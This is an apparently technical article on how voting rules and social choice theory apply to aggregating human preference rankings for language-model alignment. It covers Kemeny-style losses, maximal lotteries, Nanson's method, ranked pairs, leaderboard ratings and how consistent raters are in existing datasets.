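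Both new losses are harder to minimize than the logistic loss, which is convex and has its largest gradient on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. Soft Kemeny's gradient nearly vanishes on those pairs. If the rewards have a pair in the wrong order by 10τ, the gradient is about 1/5,500 of what it would be at a difference of zero, so training hardly corrects the error. A smaller τ brings the loss closer to Kemeny's rule but makes more of it flat. The loss can also have several local minima, so the result may depend on where training starts. Computing a Kemeny ranking exactly is NP-hard, so we shouldn't expect training with any smooth loss to find one every time.

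### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

A reward must rank the outputs, even if the majorities form a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, avoids this by not using a reward. The developer first trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two outputs and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer the first. Two language models then play a game in which each is trained to produce outputs that raters would prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy (a set of probabilities for the possible outputs) that no other policy beats more than half the time.

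Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in the 1980s. Let M(x, y) be the pairwise margin of x over y. A lottery p, which gives each output a probability, is maximal if

Σ_x Σ_y p(x) · q(y) · M(x, y) ≥ 0

for every lottery q. In other words, no other lottery has a positive expected margin against p.

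If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. The Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every rival, so no lottery beats it. Any lottery that sometimes picks another output has a negative expected margin against the Condorcet winner, so it isn't maximal. With the ten raters' rankings, the policy always produces A.

A maximal lottery always gives a Condorcet loser probability 0. The lottery ties with itself and no output beats it, so every output it sometimes picks must tie with it exactly, whereas a Condorcet loser would lose to it.

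Suppose instead that eleven raters submit these ballots:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | X > Y > Z |
| 3 | Y > Z > X |
| 2 | Z > X > Y |
| 1 | Z > Y > X |

If X beats Y by a margin of 3, Y beats Z by 5 and Z beats X by 1, the maximal lottery has to tie with each output. To tie with X, its loss from picking Y must cancel its gain from picking Z, so 3p(Y) = p(Z). To tie with Y, it needs 3p(X) = 5p(Z). Since the probabilities add up to 1, X gets 5/9, Y gets 1/9 and Z gets 3/9. In any cycle of three, each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

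In this example, every output wins one majority contest, so all three tie under Copeland. Borda gives X and Y 12 points each and Z only 9, but the maximal lottery picks Z three times as often as Y. An output's probability in a cycle depends on which outputs it is needed to counter, and that can be hard to defend to the raters who like Y.

The lottery can even lower an output's probability when that output gains support. If the rater who submitted Z > Y > X moves X above Y, X's margin over Y rises from 3 to 5 and the other margins stay the same. X's probability then falls from 5/9 to 5/11, while Z's rises to 5/11. Kim and colleagues list this failure of monotonicity among the rule's weaknesses.

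Maximal lotteries handle near-duplicates well. Suppose the model produces a copy of Z that ties with Z and has the same margins against X and Y. The two versions of Z share its probability of 3/9, and X and Y keep theirs. Under Copeland, with a tie counted as half a win, the copy makes Y the sole winner. Y now has two wins, Z and its copy have one and a half each, and X has one.

Like majority labels, a maximal lottery can use incomplete rankings without assigning points to unranked outputs. But when majorities form a cycle, its probabilities depend on the sizes of the margins, so the preference model's errors can change them. If some pairs have more comparisons than others, the developer should use each pair's share of votes, since raw margins would give frequently compared pairs more weight. Training also takes more compute, because the model trains against an opponent and its target changes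 as that opponent improves.

Developers usually keep a trained model close to its original behaviour, so it won't reach the maximal lottery exactly. But Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that in controlled experiments with language models, their method followed majority preferences more closely than standard reward-based training and handled cycles better.

### Minorities and proportional policies

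In the ten-rater example, Nash learning always produces A, so the four raters who put A last never get their favourite. Kim and colleagues object that a tiny majority can determine every output. If 51% of raters prefer one of two outputs, the policy always produces it, and if 2% of the raters change their minds, the policy always produces the other. Reward-based training without a penalty for changing the model has the same problem.

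They propose two further axioms. Population-proportional alignment requires each output's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of raters who rank it first. Population-bounded manipulability limits how much probability a group can gain for its favourite by misreporting its preferences. A group can guarantee that the policy chooses its favourite only if the group includes all the raters.

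Random dictatorship, which draws a rater at random and produces that rater's favourite, satisfies both axioms. For the ten raters, it gives A 60% and B 40%. A developer who has kept only the pairwise comparisons can't compute these probabilities, because the comparisons don't show first places, but one who still has the raters' top-truncated ballots can count them.

Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-place shares are compatible with the pairwise data and choose a policy that fits them. Everyone who puts an output first prefers it to each rival, so its first-place share can't exceed its lowest pairwise share. For A, B and C, these upper limits are 60%, 40% and 10%. If the policy's probabilities are proportional to these limits, A gets 55%, B 36% and C 9%, although nobody put C first.

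Their method also has a setting that gradually moves the policy towards the Condorcet winner. This is possible because only a Condorcet winner can have a limit above 50%, so giving more and more weight to the largest limit eventually selects that winner.

Population-proportional alignment conflicts with Condorcet-loser consistency. In the earlier plurality example, four of nine raters put X first, although X loses to both rivals by 5 to 4. Population-proportional alignment requires the policy to produce X some of the time. A developer must therefore decide whether the policy should ever produce an output that a large minority ranks first and a majority ranks last.

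Proportionality can also reduce how often raters see their favourite, on average. If the policy always produces A, six of the ten raters see their favourite. If it produces A 60% of the time and B 40%, B's four supporters see their favourite more often than before, but the average across all ten raters falls from 60% to 52%. This may be a fair trade when people ask for a poem or an opinion. If the minority prefers an answer with a factual error, there is little reason to produce it in proportion to its support.

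### How likely are majority cycles?

If majorities rarely form cycles, most of these methods usually lead to the same output. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 very quickly as the number of outputs grows. They assume that each rater's ranking is uniformly random or comes from a Luce model, which uses weights to make some rankings more likely than others. The weights must stay within fixed bounds however many outputs there are. The result is about a growing number of outputs, although Dong and colleagues describe it as being about a growing number of raters.

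A cycle among poor outputs does no harm if a Condorcet winner beats them all, so Liu and colleagues also calculate the probability that a Condorcet winner exists. With n outputs, this probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three raters and 1/n for any even number of raters.

They see this as an advantage because Nash learning mixes several outputs exactly when no Condorcet winner exists, which would preserve some minority preferences without an extra rule. But a mixture from a cycle isn't the same as proportional representation. In the eleven-rater example, Y and Z each have three first places, yet Z is three times as likely to appear.

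These probabilities don't measure how often real raters produce cycles. If rankings are uniformly random, two raters agree on a pair only half the time, compared with about 73% for the InstructGPT labelers. The Luce model allows more agreement, but its weights are bounded. If no weight can be more than ten times another, each rater has at least a 9% chance of preferring the worst output to the best, which is too high when one output answers the question and the other is gibberish.

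The theorem is also about large sets of outputs, but raters usually compare only a few. With three outputs and three raters, even uniformly random rankings produce a cycle only 5.6% of the time.

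## Choosing one output from ranked judgments

A developer who only needs the best of several outputs to one prompt can count the ballots directly, without a reward model. Picking the output with the highest averaged Borda score can miss the Condorcet winner, as it does with the ten raters. Eliminating outputs in rounds by their averaged Borda scores always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. The mathematician Edward Nanson proposed this method in 1882.

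### Elimination by averaged Borda

For truncated ballots, the method works as follows:

1. Score every remaining output by averaged Borda.
2. If all the scores are equal, stop and declare a tie.
3. Otherwise, drop every output whose score is at or below the average.
4. Delete the dropped outputs from the ballots. If one output is left, it wins. If several are left, go back to step 1.

For the ten raters, the average score is 10, so the method drops C, which has 5 points. With only A and B left, A wins 6 to 4.

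The method always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. A Condorcet winner always scores above average, and deleting other outputs doesn't change its margins against the rest, so it survives every round. A Condorcet loser always scores below average, so the method eliminates it in the first round.

Short ballots need no special treatment. If a rater named only A and the method drops A, the ballot gives every remaining output the same number of points. The scores depend only on the pairwise margins, so the developer can calculate the margins once and, in each round, drop every output whose margins against the other remaining outputs add up to zero or less.

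In the Queens primary, elimination would drop Van Bramer first and then pick Richards, the Condorcet winner whom averaged Borda missed.

The result depends on giving unranked outputs the average of the remaining points. In the earlier nine-rater example, only A, the Condorcet loser, scores above the average under pessimistic Borda, so the first round would drop B, C and D. Averaged Borda drops A instead, after which B, C and D tie with 9 points each.

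### What elimination gives up

Nanson's method violates reinforcement, as does any anonymous and neutral rule that always picks the Condorcet winner. Suppose two raters submit A > B > C, two submit B > C > A and two submit C > A > B, so the three outputs tie in this group. In a second group, two raters submit B > A > C and one submits A > B > C, so B wins. Reinforcement requires B to win when the groups pool their ballots, but A then beats both B and C by 5 to 4, so Nanson's method picks A.

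Nanson's method also violates monotonicity, which averaged Borda satisfies. Suppose seven raters rank four outputs.

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > B > C > D |
| 2 | C > A > D > B |
| 1 | C > B > A > D |
| 1 | B > C > A > D |

The scores are 15 for A, 11 for B, 14 for C and 2 for D. The average is 10.5, so the method drops D, the only output below it. In the second round, A has 8 points, C has 7 and B has 6. The average is 7 and only A is above it, so A wins.

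Now the rater who submitted C > B > A > D moves A above B. B falls to 10 points and is eliminated in the first round along with D. A then faces C alone and loses 4 to 3. The added support for A caused its loss by eliminating B too early, since B's presence had been keeping C's score down.

This can't happen to a Condorcet winner, which remains one if a rater moves it up. Raters who never see the other ballots could hardly exploit the failure, but it may embarrass a developer who has to explain the choice to them.

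### Ranked pairs and OpenAssistant

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, also picks the Condorcet winner but satisfies monotonicity. It lists the majority results from strongest to weakest and accepts them one at a time, skipping any result that would form a cycle with those already accepted. The accepted results give a ranking.

In the earlier eleven-rater example, Y beats Z by 5 votes, X beats Y by 3 and Z beats X by 1. Ranked pairs accepts the first two results and skips the third because it would create a cycle, so the ranking is X > Y > Z. A Condorcet winner always comes first, because a cycle through it would need an output that beats it. By similar reasoning, a Condorcet loser always comes last.

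OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, used a variant of this method. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, collected with the help of more than 13,500 volunteers. Volunteers ranked the replies to a message by dragging them into order. The project then merged the rankings for each message into one because individual preferences varied widely.

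The published settings required three rankings and allowed at most two replies to a message, although the project changed its settings during collection. With two replies, ranked pairs is the same as a majority vote among three people, so the method makes a difference only for messages with more replies.

The account of the merging does not cover incomplete rankings. They may have occurred, since the project counted how many rankings each reply had taken part in, and those rankings need not all have contained the same replies. A ballot that doesn't order a pair can simply be left out of that pair's count, but the developer must still decide what makes a majority strong. Kilcher and colleagues measure strength in their example by the number of ballots in favour. On complete ballots, this gives the same order as the margin. On truncated ballots, it may not:

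| Raters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 8 | A > {B, C} |
| 8 | B > C > A |
| 3 | C > A > B |
| 1 | A > B > C |

| Result | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 12 to 8 | 4 |
| C beats A | 11 to 9 | 2 |
| B beats C | 9 to 3 | 6 |

If the strength of a win is its margin, ranked pairs skips C's win over A, and A comes first. If strength is the number of votes in favour, ranked pairs skips B's win over C, and C comes first, although only three of the twenty raters ranked it first. B's win over C looks weak by this count only because eight raters ranked neither above the other. The margin seems the better measure here, and Nanson's method, which also uses margins, picks A too.

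OpenAssistant trained its reward models on the merged rankings, so each pair of replies had one label whether the volunteers had been unanimous or split 2 to 1, as in training on majority labels. The published data contain the merged ranks but not the individual rankings, so nobody can recount the votes under another rule.

### Voting over a model's own answers

The ballots can also come from the model. In self-consistency, a developer samples several answers to the same question, each with its own chain of reasoning, and picks the most common final answer. Researchers call this majority voting, although it is plurality voting, since the winner may have less than half the votes.

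Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, had language models rank several possible answers in each sample instead of giving one. They drew eight samples per question and combined the rankings using Borda, instant-runoff voting, or reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of questions about science, common sense, algebra, dates, general facts and scrambled words.

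| Model | Majority voting | Borda | Instant runoff | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.13 | 64.72 | 64.76 | 65.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.04 | 70.72 | 71.25 | 71.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71.36 | 76.21 | 76.30 | 76.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.93 | 87.09 | 87.41 | 87.30 |

For all ten models in the study, Borda had a higher average than majority voting but the lowest of the three ranked methods. When only one answer is correct, the order of the wrong answers may be mostly noise, which would favour rules that give most of their weight to the top places. Reciprocal rank is one such scoring rule. With four options, if last place counts as zero, second place is worth a third as much as first and third place a ninth as much.

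Borda's effect varied widely between tasks. For Llama-3-8B, its average gain was 2.7 points, and unscrambling words contributed 1.9 of them. On algebra problems, Borda lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 86.22% to 85.04%.

Some of the gain may not come from the voting rule. Wang and colleagues varied the number of answers on each ballot. On the general-facts questions, their methods beat majority voting even with one answer per ballot, when all three methods just count first choices. Something else must explain that difference, perhaps the example answers in the prompt. On the common-sense questions, they beat majority voting only with two or more answers per ballot.

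They also tested best-of-N selection, in which a reward model scores the sampled answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. For Llama-3-8B this reached 68.53%, less than any of the ranked methods. The result depends on the reward model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, and a better one might have produced a higher result than the ranked methods.

All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. Borda's gain was only 0.16 points for GPT-4-turbo, the strongest of them, so we shouldn't expect Borda to help much with current models on questions this easy. The study also doesn't show which rule is best for human raters, because it measured how often a vote picked the correct answer, and outputs such as poems and advice have no answer key.

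### Spending a fixed number of comparisons

When people judge outputs, a developer also has to decide which ones they should compare. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated this choice with 100 items, each with a hidden true value. An item's chance of winning a comparison depended on the difference between the two items' values, and pairs with similar values often tied. They measured success by the correlation between estimated and true values.

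Their "Borda–Copeland" method compares every item with every other and scores each by its number of wins in individual comparisons. Despite the method's name, this is Borda scoring, not the Copeland rule. One full round of 4,950 comparisons gave a correlation of about 0.96.

The alternative is a Swiss tournament, which chess organizers use when there are too many players for everyone to play everyone else. Each round pairs items with similar running scores. The version that did best, Swiss InfoGain, prioritizes pairs whose result is hardest to predict. It scores each pair x and y by p(1−p), where p is the estimated probability that x beats y. This score is largest at p = 0.5.

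With few comparisons, Swiss InfoGain gave the best estimates, ahead of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs. Borda–Copeland did best with many comparisons, but it clearly overtook Swiss InfoGain only after more than 15,000. The Bradley–Terry model needed about 20,000 to match Borda–Copeland.

The size of the saving is uncertain. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that Swiss InfoGain used about 550 comparisons in one experiment and an average of just under 2,500 in another. Their Bradley–Terry baseline may also be too weak when there are few comparisons. The published algorithm for it starts with equal ratings and takes only 20 gradient steps of size 0.01. With 550 comparisons, each item appears about eleven times, and by a rough calculation the ratings are still far from the best fit after those 20 steps.

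The simulated raters all share the same true values and differ only by chance, so any conflict between Borda and the majority is also due to chance. When raters' true values differ, the choice of pairs can change the winner, as extra comparisons between A and B did in the ten-rater example. A Swiss tournament compares the leading items with each other more often than with weak ones, so a developer who fits ratings to Swiss pairs may end up with A without having decided to favour majorities.

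Correlation across 100 items is also the wrong measure if the developer wants only the best one. The knockout method described earlier would find a Condorcet winner by comparing at most 192 of the 4,950 pairs, although each pair compared would need enough raters to establish a majority.

### Ordering models on a leaderboard

Leaderboards rank whole models instead of single outputs. On LMArena's leaderboard, people vote between two models' answers, and some models appear in far fewer of these comparisons than others. According to *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its leaderboard software, the code now reweights the data to treat such models fairly. On other leaderboards, each task or game is treated as a ballot that ranks the models by how well they did.

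Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, propose a rating method for both kinds. Each model x gets a rating θ(x) between fixed limits, chosen to minimize

Σ W(x, y) · σ((θ(y) − θ(x))/τ),

summed over all ordered pairs. This is the Soft Kemeny loss with limits on the ratings.

At the lowest possible loss, a Condorcet winner has the highest rating allowed. To see why, take a Condorcet winner c and a rival y. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), their two terms add up to

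W(y, c) + M(c, y) · σ((θ(y) − θ(c))/τ),

where M(c, y) is c's margin over y. The margin is positive, so raising θ(c) always lowers the loss, until c reaches the upper limit.

Other models can reach the limit too. For the ten raters, with τ = 1 and ratings from 0 to 100, the best ratings are 100 for A, about 51 for B and 0 for C. If ratings run only from 0 to 2, A and B tie at 2, because B's large margin over C outweighs its small loss to A. The range therefore has to be wide compared with τ.

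Lanctot and colleagues compare their method with Elo, the chess rating system, which is a Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. Suppose two voters submit A > B > C and three submit C > A > B. Elo rates A highest because A wins seven pairwise votes to C's six, while their method rates C, the Condorcet winner, highest.

Since training can stop at a local minimum, they also tested how often the method finds the Condorcet winner, using 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public collection that includes elections and sports results. They grouped the sets by number of alternatives. In the groups with up to 500 alternatives, the method put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of the sets that had one. With more than 500 alternatives, it did so in 56%.

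In simulated tournaments with 20 players, the method came closest to the true ranking when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. Borda did badly there, partly because it rewards players for appearing often. The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, among 52,958 people. Each game's final order contains 21 pairs of players. In games not used for fitting, the fitted ranking got an average of 8.10 pairs wrong, compared with 8.34 for Elo and an expected 10.5 for random guessing, so the gain is real but modest. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to 16 candidate algorithms, treating each game as a voter.

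Majority cycles may be more common on leaderboards than among raters. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied a version of MMLU, a test with 57 subjects, that records several metrics for each language model. They let each metric rank the models. On formal logic, three metrics produced these ballots:

| Metric | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 > Qwen1.5 > GPT-3.5 |
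| Time | Qwen1.5 > GPT-3.5 > GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 > GPT-4 > Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by 2 to 1. The researchers searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

The voters here are metrics, so the figure doesn't measure how often human raters' judgments form cycles. Accuracy and speed often conflict, whereas people who judge the same answers usually share some standards. The search also counts a subject if any of its combinations produces a cycle, even if the cycle is among models far from the top.

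Borda avoids cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues found that this could happen in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, for example, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all fifteen models already in the ranking, moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth.

They also identify conditions that rule out cycles, such as single-peaked rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed in a line so that each metric ranks one model first and, on each side of it, ranks models lower the farther away they are. The rankings were single-peaked for every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or about 41%.

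When the condition fails, a better voting rule may not help the developer. In the formal logic example, every anonymous and neutral rule produces a three-way tie. Anonymity is easy to defend when the voters are people, but here it gives an output's length as much weight as its accuracy. A developer who cares more about accuracy can give it more weight.

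## How real raters' rankings depart from the assumptions

The theorems assume that several people have ranked the same outputs, that each person has a stable order in mind, and that an unranked output is worse than the ranked ones or tied with them. A developer who relies on the theorems also hopes that raters order the bottom of a list as carefully as the top, judge quality rather than layout, and resemble the people who will use the model. We can check some of these conditions with existing datasets, although few contain rankings of more than two outputs.

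### How many people judge the same outputs

Datasets that collect several opinions per prompt usually show raters only two outputs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) studies one of them, MultiPref, in which four people judge each pair. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) and its larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judge each pair. On LMArena, users judge two answers to their own queries, so each pair usually gets one vote.

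The largest collections often reuse judgments made elsewhere. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers. More than nine-tenths of them must come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, since the other two sources are far too small. An answer on those sites counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier answer. This rule partly allows for the extra time that early answers have to collect votes, but nobody knows how many voters read both answers.

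| Dataset | Outputs per prompt | People judging them | What the data record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 2 | 1 | The better output |
| PRISM | Several | 1 | A score for each output |
| LMArena votes | 2 | 1 | The better output, or a draw |
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 | The better output and by how much, or a tie |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2 | 3 to 5 | The better output and by how much |
| Community Alignment | 4 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts | One favourite |
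| Forum part of LFQA-HP-1M | 2 or more | Unknown | Net votes and time of posting |

None of these datasets can contain a majority cycle at a single prompt, regardless of the raters' preferences. Two outputs can't form a cycle, and neither can one person's scores. In Community Alignment, X beats Y exactly when more raters chose X, so the recorded majorities rank outputs by their number of first choices. The forum rule can't produce a cycle either, because if A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B is later and higher-scoring than C, then A is also later and higher-scoring than C.

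Majorities in Community Alignment also rest on fewer raters than they appear to. Each ballot orders three of the six pairs, so on average only five of ten raters order a given pair.

Some datasets remove disagreement before anyone trains on them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* averages the three most similar scores for each pair and drops the pair if those three are more than two points apart. Suppose five people score a pair 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where positive scores favour the first output. The three most similar scores give a label of 2 after rounding, a clear preference, although all five average zero. This filtering raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The higher figure describes the filtered labels and is a poor measure of how far the raters agreed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also leaves the most disputed pairs out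 of reward model training, but publishes them so others can study the disagreement.

Complete rankings by several people are rare. OpenAssistant collected them but published only the merged order. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) comes closer to what the theory requires. Nine assessors, some human and some language models, each ranked the subject lines that eleven models wrote for 137 emails to a counselling service. Writing subject lines is a much narrower task than most prompts involve.

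### Whether raters agree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

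The study is small, and chance could explain the gap between 74% and 59%. But the conditions favoured consistency, because the participants were judging answers to questions they had really asked, and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. The researchers left out slight preferences because they distrusted them, which reduced the number of judgments with a preferred answer from 673 to 291.

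Ignoring ties, a rater who picks her usual favourite of two outputs 80% of the time will match her own earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two such raters with the same usual favourite would also agree only 68% of the time. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so some of their apparent disagreement may come from individual labelers' inconsistency.

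Slips of this kind favour neither Borda nor majority rule. If each of the ten raters from the earlier example reversed 20% of their pairwise judgments at random, all the margins would shrink by the same factor on average, and A would still win by majority and B by Borda. Slips affect the results of small groups more. A 60% majority for A becomes 56%, and the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters prefer A falls from 65% to 59%. If people slip more often on close pairs, the margins shrink unevenly. That can change the Borda winner, whereas the majority still prefers the same output in each pair as long as slips are equally common on both sides.

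Slips can also make one person's judgments cycle. If someone has a definite order for three outputs but reverses each pair 20% of the time, their judgments will form a cycle in 16% of cases. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using such cycles to measure consistency, so that nobody has to judge the same pair twice. The test works only if raters judge pairs separately, because a form that asks for a ranking forces every ballot to be transitive and so hides the slips. A cycle may also mean that the rater changed criteria, for example by judging two pairs on grammar and the third on fluency.

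Raters' scores vary more than their choices do. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attribute 25 of these cases to content that gives no basis for a preference, and 14 to answers that people can reasonably judge in different ways, such as a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

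In another dataset, PluriHarms, people score prompts for harmfulness. When two prompts said the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

These figures probably overstate the problem for rankings. A person who scores everything 20 points higher on Tuesday than on Monday gives inconsistent scores but may rank everything in the same order both days. A closer measure comes from pairs in which Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. Raters put these pairs in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

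Inconsistent raters may also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Giving every ballot equal weight is therefore a drawback if some ballots contain little information. But removing raters at random would also overturn some close majorities, and a person who scores nearly everything at the top of the scale will automatically look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, ideology and personality hardly predict who is inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for inconsistency with a questionnaire.

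Repeating some items tests raters' consistency more directly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed people some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, and included pairs of identical answers to catch inattention. Its raters were highly consistent, but they judged how similar two answers were, which may be easier than judging which is better.

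### Agreement between raters

How much people agree depends heavily on what they compare. *Diverging Preferences* reports agreement of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more. By contrast, nine people rated 300 responses in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.967.

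These measures aren't directly comparable. A correlation over 300 responses is high if the raters can all tell the good responses from the bad ones, even if they would disagree on the order of four good answers to the same prompt, which is what a ranking records.

The subject-line study measures agreement on the order itself. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 between assessors. If there were no ties, they ordered between 74% and 86% of pairs the same way. The two people who agreed most did so on 83% of pairs, and the two language models that agreed most did so on slightly more.

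Low agreement makes close contests more common, and the voting rules disagree mostly in close contests. In MultiPref, four people judge each pair, so many pairs must end in a 2-to-2 tie or a 3-to-1 result that another group of four would reverse. A developer can estimate how fragile the results are by repeatedly dropping one rater at random and counting how often the winner changes.

### Ties and unranked outputs

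Raters often declare ties when the form lets them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of LMArena votes, about 160,000 in total, and found that 30% to 40% of each set were draws. In the ChatGPT study, raters chose "about the same", the middle of five options, 18% of the time.

Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues ignored draws when updating the ratings. Across four rating systems, this improved predictions of later votes by an average relative 0.5% to 3%, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes didn't help.

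They then looked for what makes a draw likely. Among 3,000 votes, draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries as on others, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the two models' ratings had almost no effect, except that draws were slightly rarer between the most unequal models. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos assumed in their simulations that ties become more common as two items' values get closer. The finding and the assumption don't strictly conflict, since models with very different ratings can give equally good answers to an easy question.

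For the same reason, these findings don't show that a developer should drop ties when scoring outputs. A draw on an easy question is much better evidence about the two answers than about the two models. Giving each answer half a point, as averaged Borda does, still represents that judgment correctly. The half point is harder to defend when a rater leaves outputs unranked on a subjective prompt. Draws were less common on the most subjective queries, so the rater may well have had a preference they didn't record.

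A tie also doesn't show whether the rater thought both outputs were good or both were useless. The distinction doesn't affect the comparison between those two, but it matters once there is a third output, because a rater who ties two outputs at the top and one who rejects both have opposite opinions about how they compare with the rest.

People also differ in how readily they declare ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas produced by language models, two human annotators gave the same judgment in 44% of cases and preferred opposite ideas in 10%. In the other 46%, one declared a tie and the other chose a side. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) asked three people to rank prompts by how realistic they seemed. On average, 83% of the human rankings contained ties, and 37% tied every prompt. Language models doing the same task used ties in 24% of rankings.

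Raters who call a slight preference a tie can change which output wins a majority. Suppose seven raters slightly prefer Y and five slightly prefer X. If three of Y's supporters declare a tie and everyone else states their preference, X wins by 5 to 4. Splitting the ties gives 6.5 to 5.5, so X still wins. Both averaged Borda and majority rule therefore favour the output whose supporters are more willing to state a slight preference. A developer can compare how often different raters declare ties, or ask raters to choose an output first and then rate how strongly they prefer it.

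### Whether lower positions are less reliable

A common worry about long rankings is that people order their favourites carefully and the rest carelessly. To measure this directly, a developer would have to ask people to rank the same outputs twice and compare how stable each position is. The nearest evidence is the repeated ChatGPT comparisons, in which slight preferences seemed less stable than strong ones. The order of the bottom outputs would be similarly unstable if raters can't easily tell them apart or don't care about their order. But two excellent answers can also be hard to tell apart, so the top of a ballot isn't necessarily more reliable.

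Suppose a rater orders the best four of twenty outputs carefully and the other sixteen at random. The order of 120 of the ballot's 190 pairs is then random. Borda gives the last sixteen outputs between 0 and 15 points each. On average each gets 7.5, the same score averaged Borda would give it if the rater had stopped after four. The random order adds only noise, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points per output on each ballot.

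A developer who suspects this can cut the ballots after fourth place and use averaged Borda, which preserves the guarantee about Condorcet losers on the shortened ballots. Keeping complete ballots and reducing the steps between the lower positions would lose the guarantee, because the rule would no longer be Borda.

The damage is greater if the careless part of the order isn't random. On a form where people drag outputs into position, a tired rater may leave the last sixteen as they appeared on the screen. If everyone sees the same starting order, the first of these sixteen gets 15 points more than the last from every such ballot. Giving each rater a different random starting order cancels this effect on average. It also makes the carelessness detectable, because the final order of the lower outputs should not correlate with the starting order if raters really ranked them.

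### Order, similarity and style

Random display order also protects comparisons between two outputs. Suppose 20% of raters always choose whichever output comes first, and 45% of the others prefer X to Y. If everyone sees X first, X wins with 56% of the votes. If the order is random, X gets 46% and Y wins, by a slightly smaller margin than it would among the other raters alone.

Randomization doesn't help with features of the text itself, such as its length or formatting. Before correcting for length, a developer has to decide whether liking a longer answer is a bias or a preference. If raters choose long answers because those answers contain more useful information, removing the effect of length would remove part of what the raters wanted.

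Jahan and colleagues examined which features predict people's choices in a sample of 5,074 pairs from their dataset. Coherence and completeness had the largest weights, and factuality, conciseness and the use of examples had moderate weights. Automatic tools scored the features, and a feature that the tools measure badly will get too small a weight, so the results don't prove that readers care more about coherence than about factuality.

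Agreeable answers don't seem to have had an advantage in Community Alignment. In the dataset's English portion, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found the chosen response more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%. The chosen response was the single most agreeable of the four in only 4.8% of cases, but many sets of four may have had no single most agreeable response, since two-thirds of the pairs were equally agreeable.

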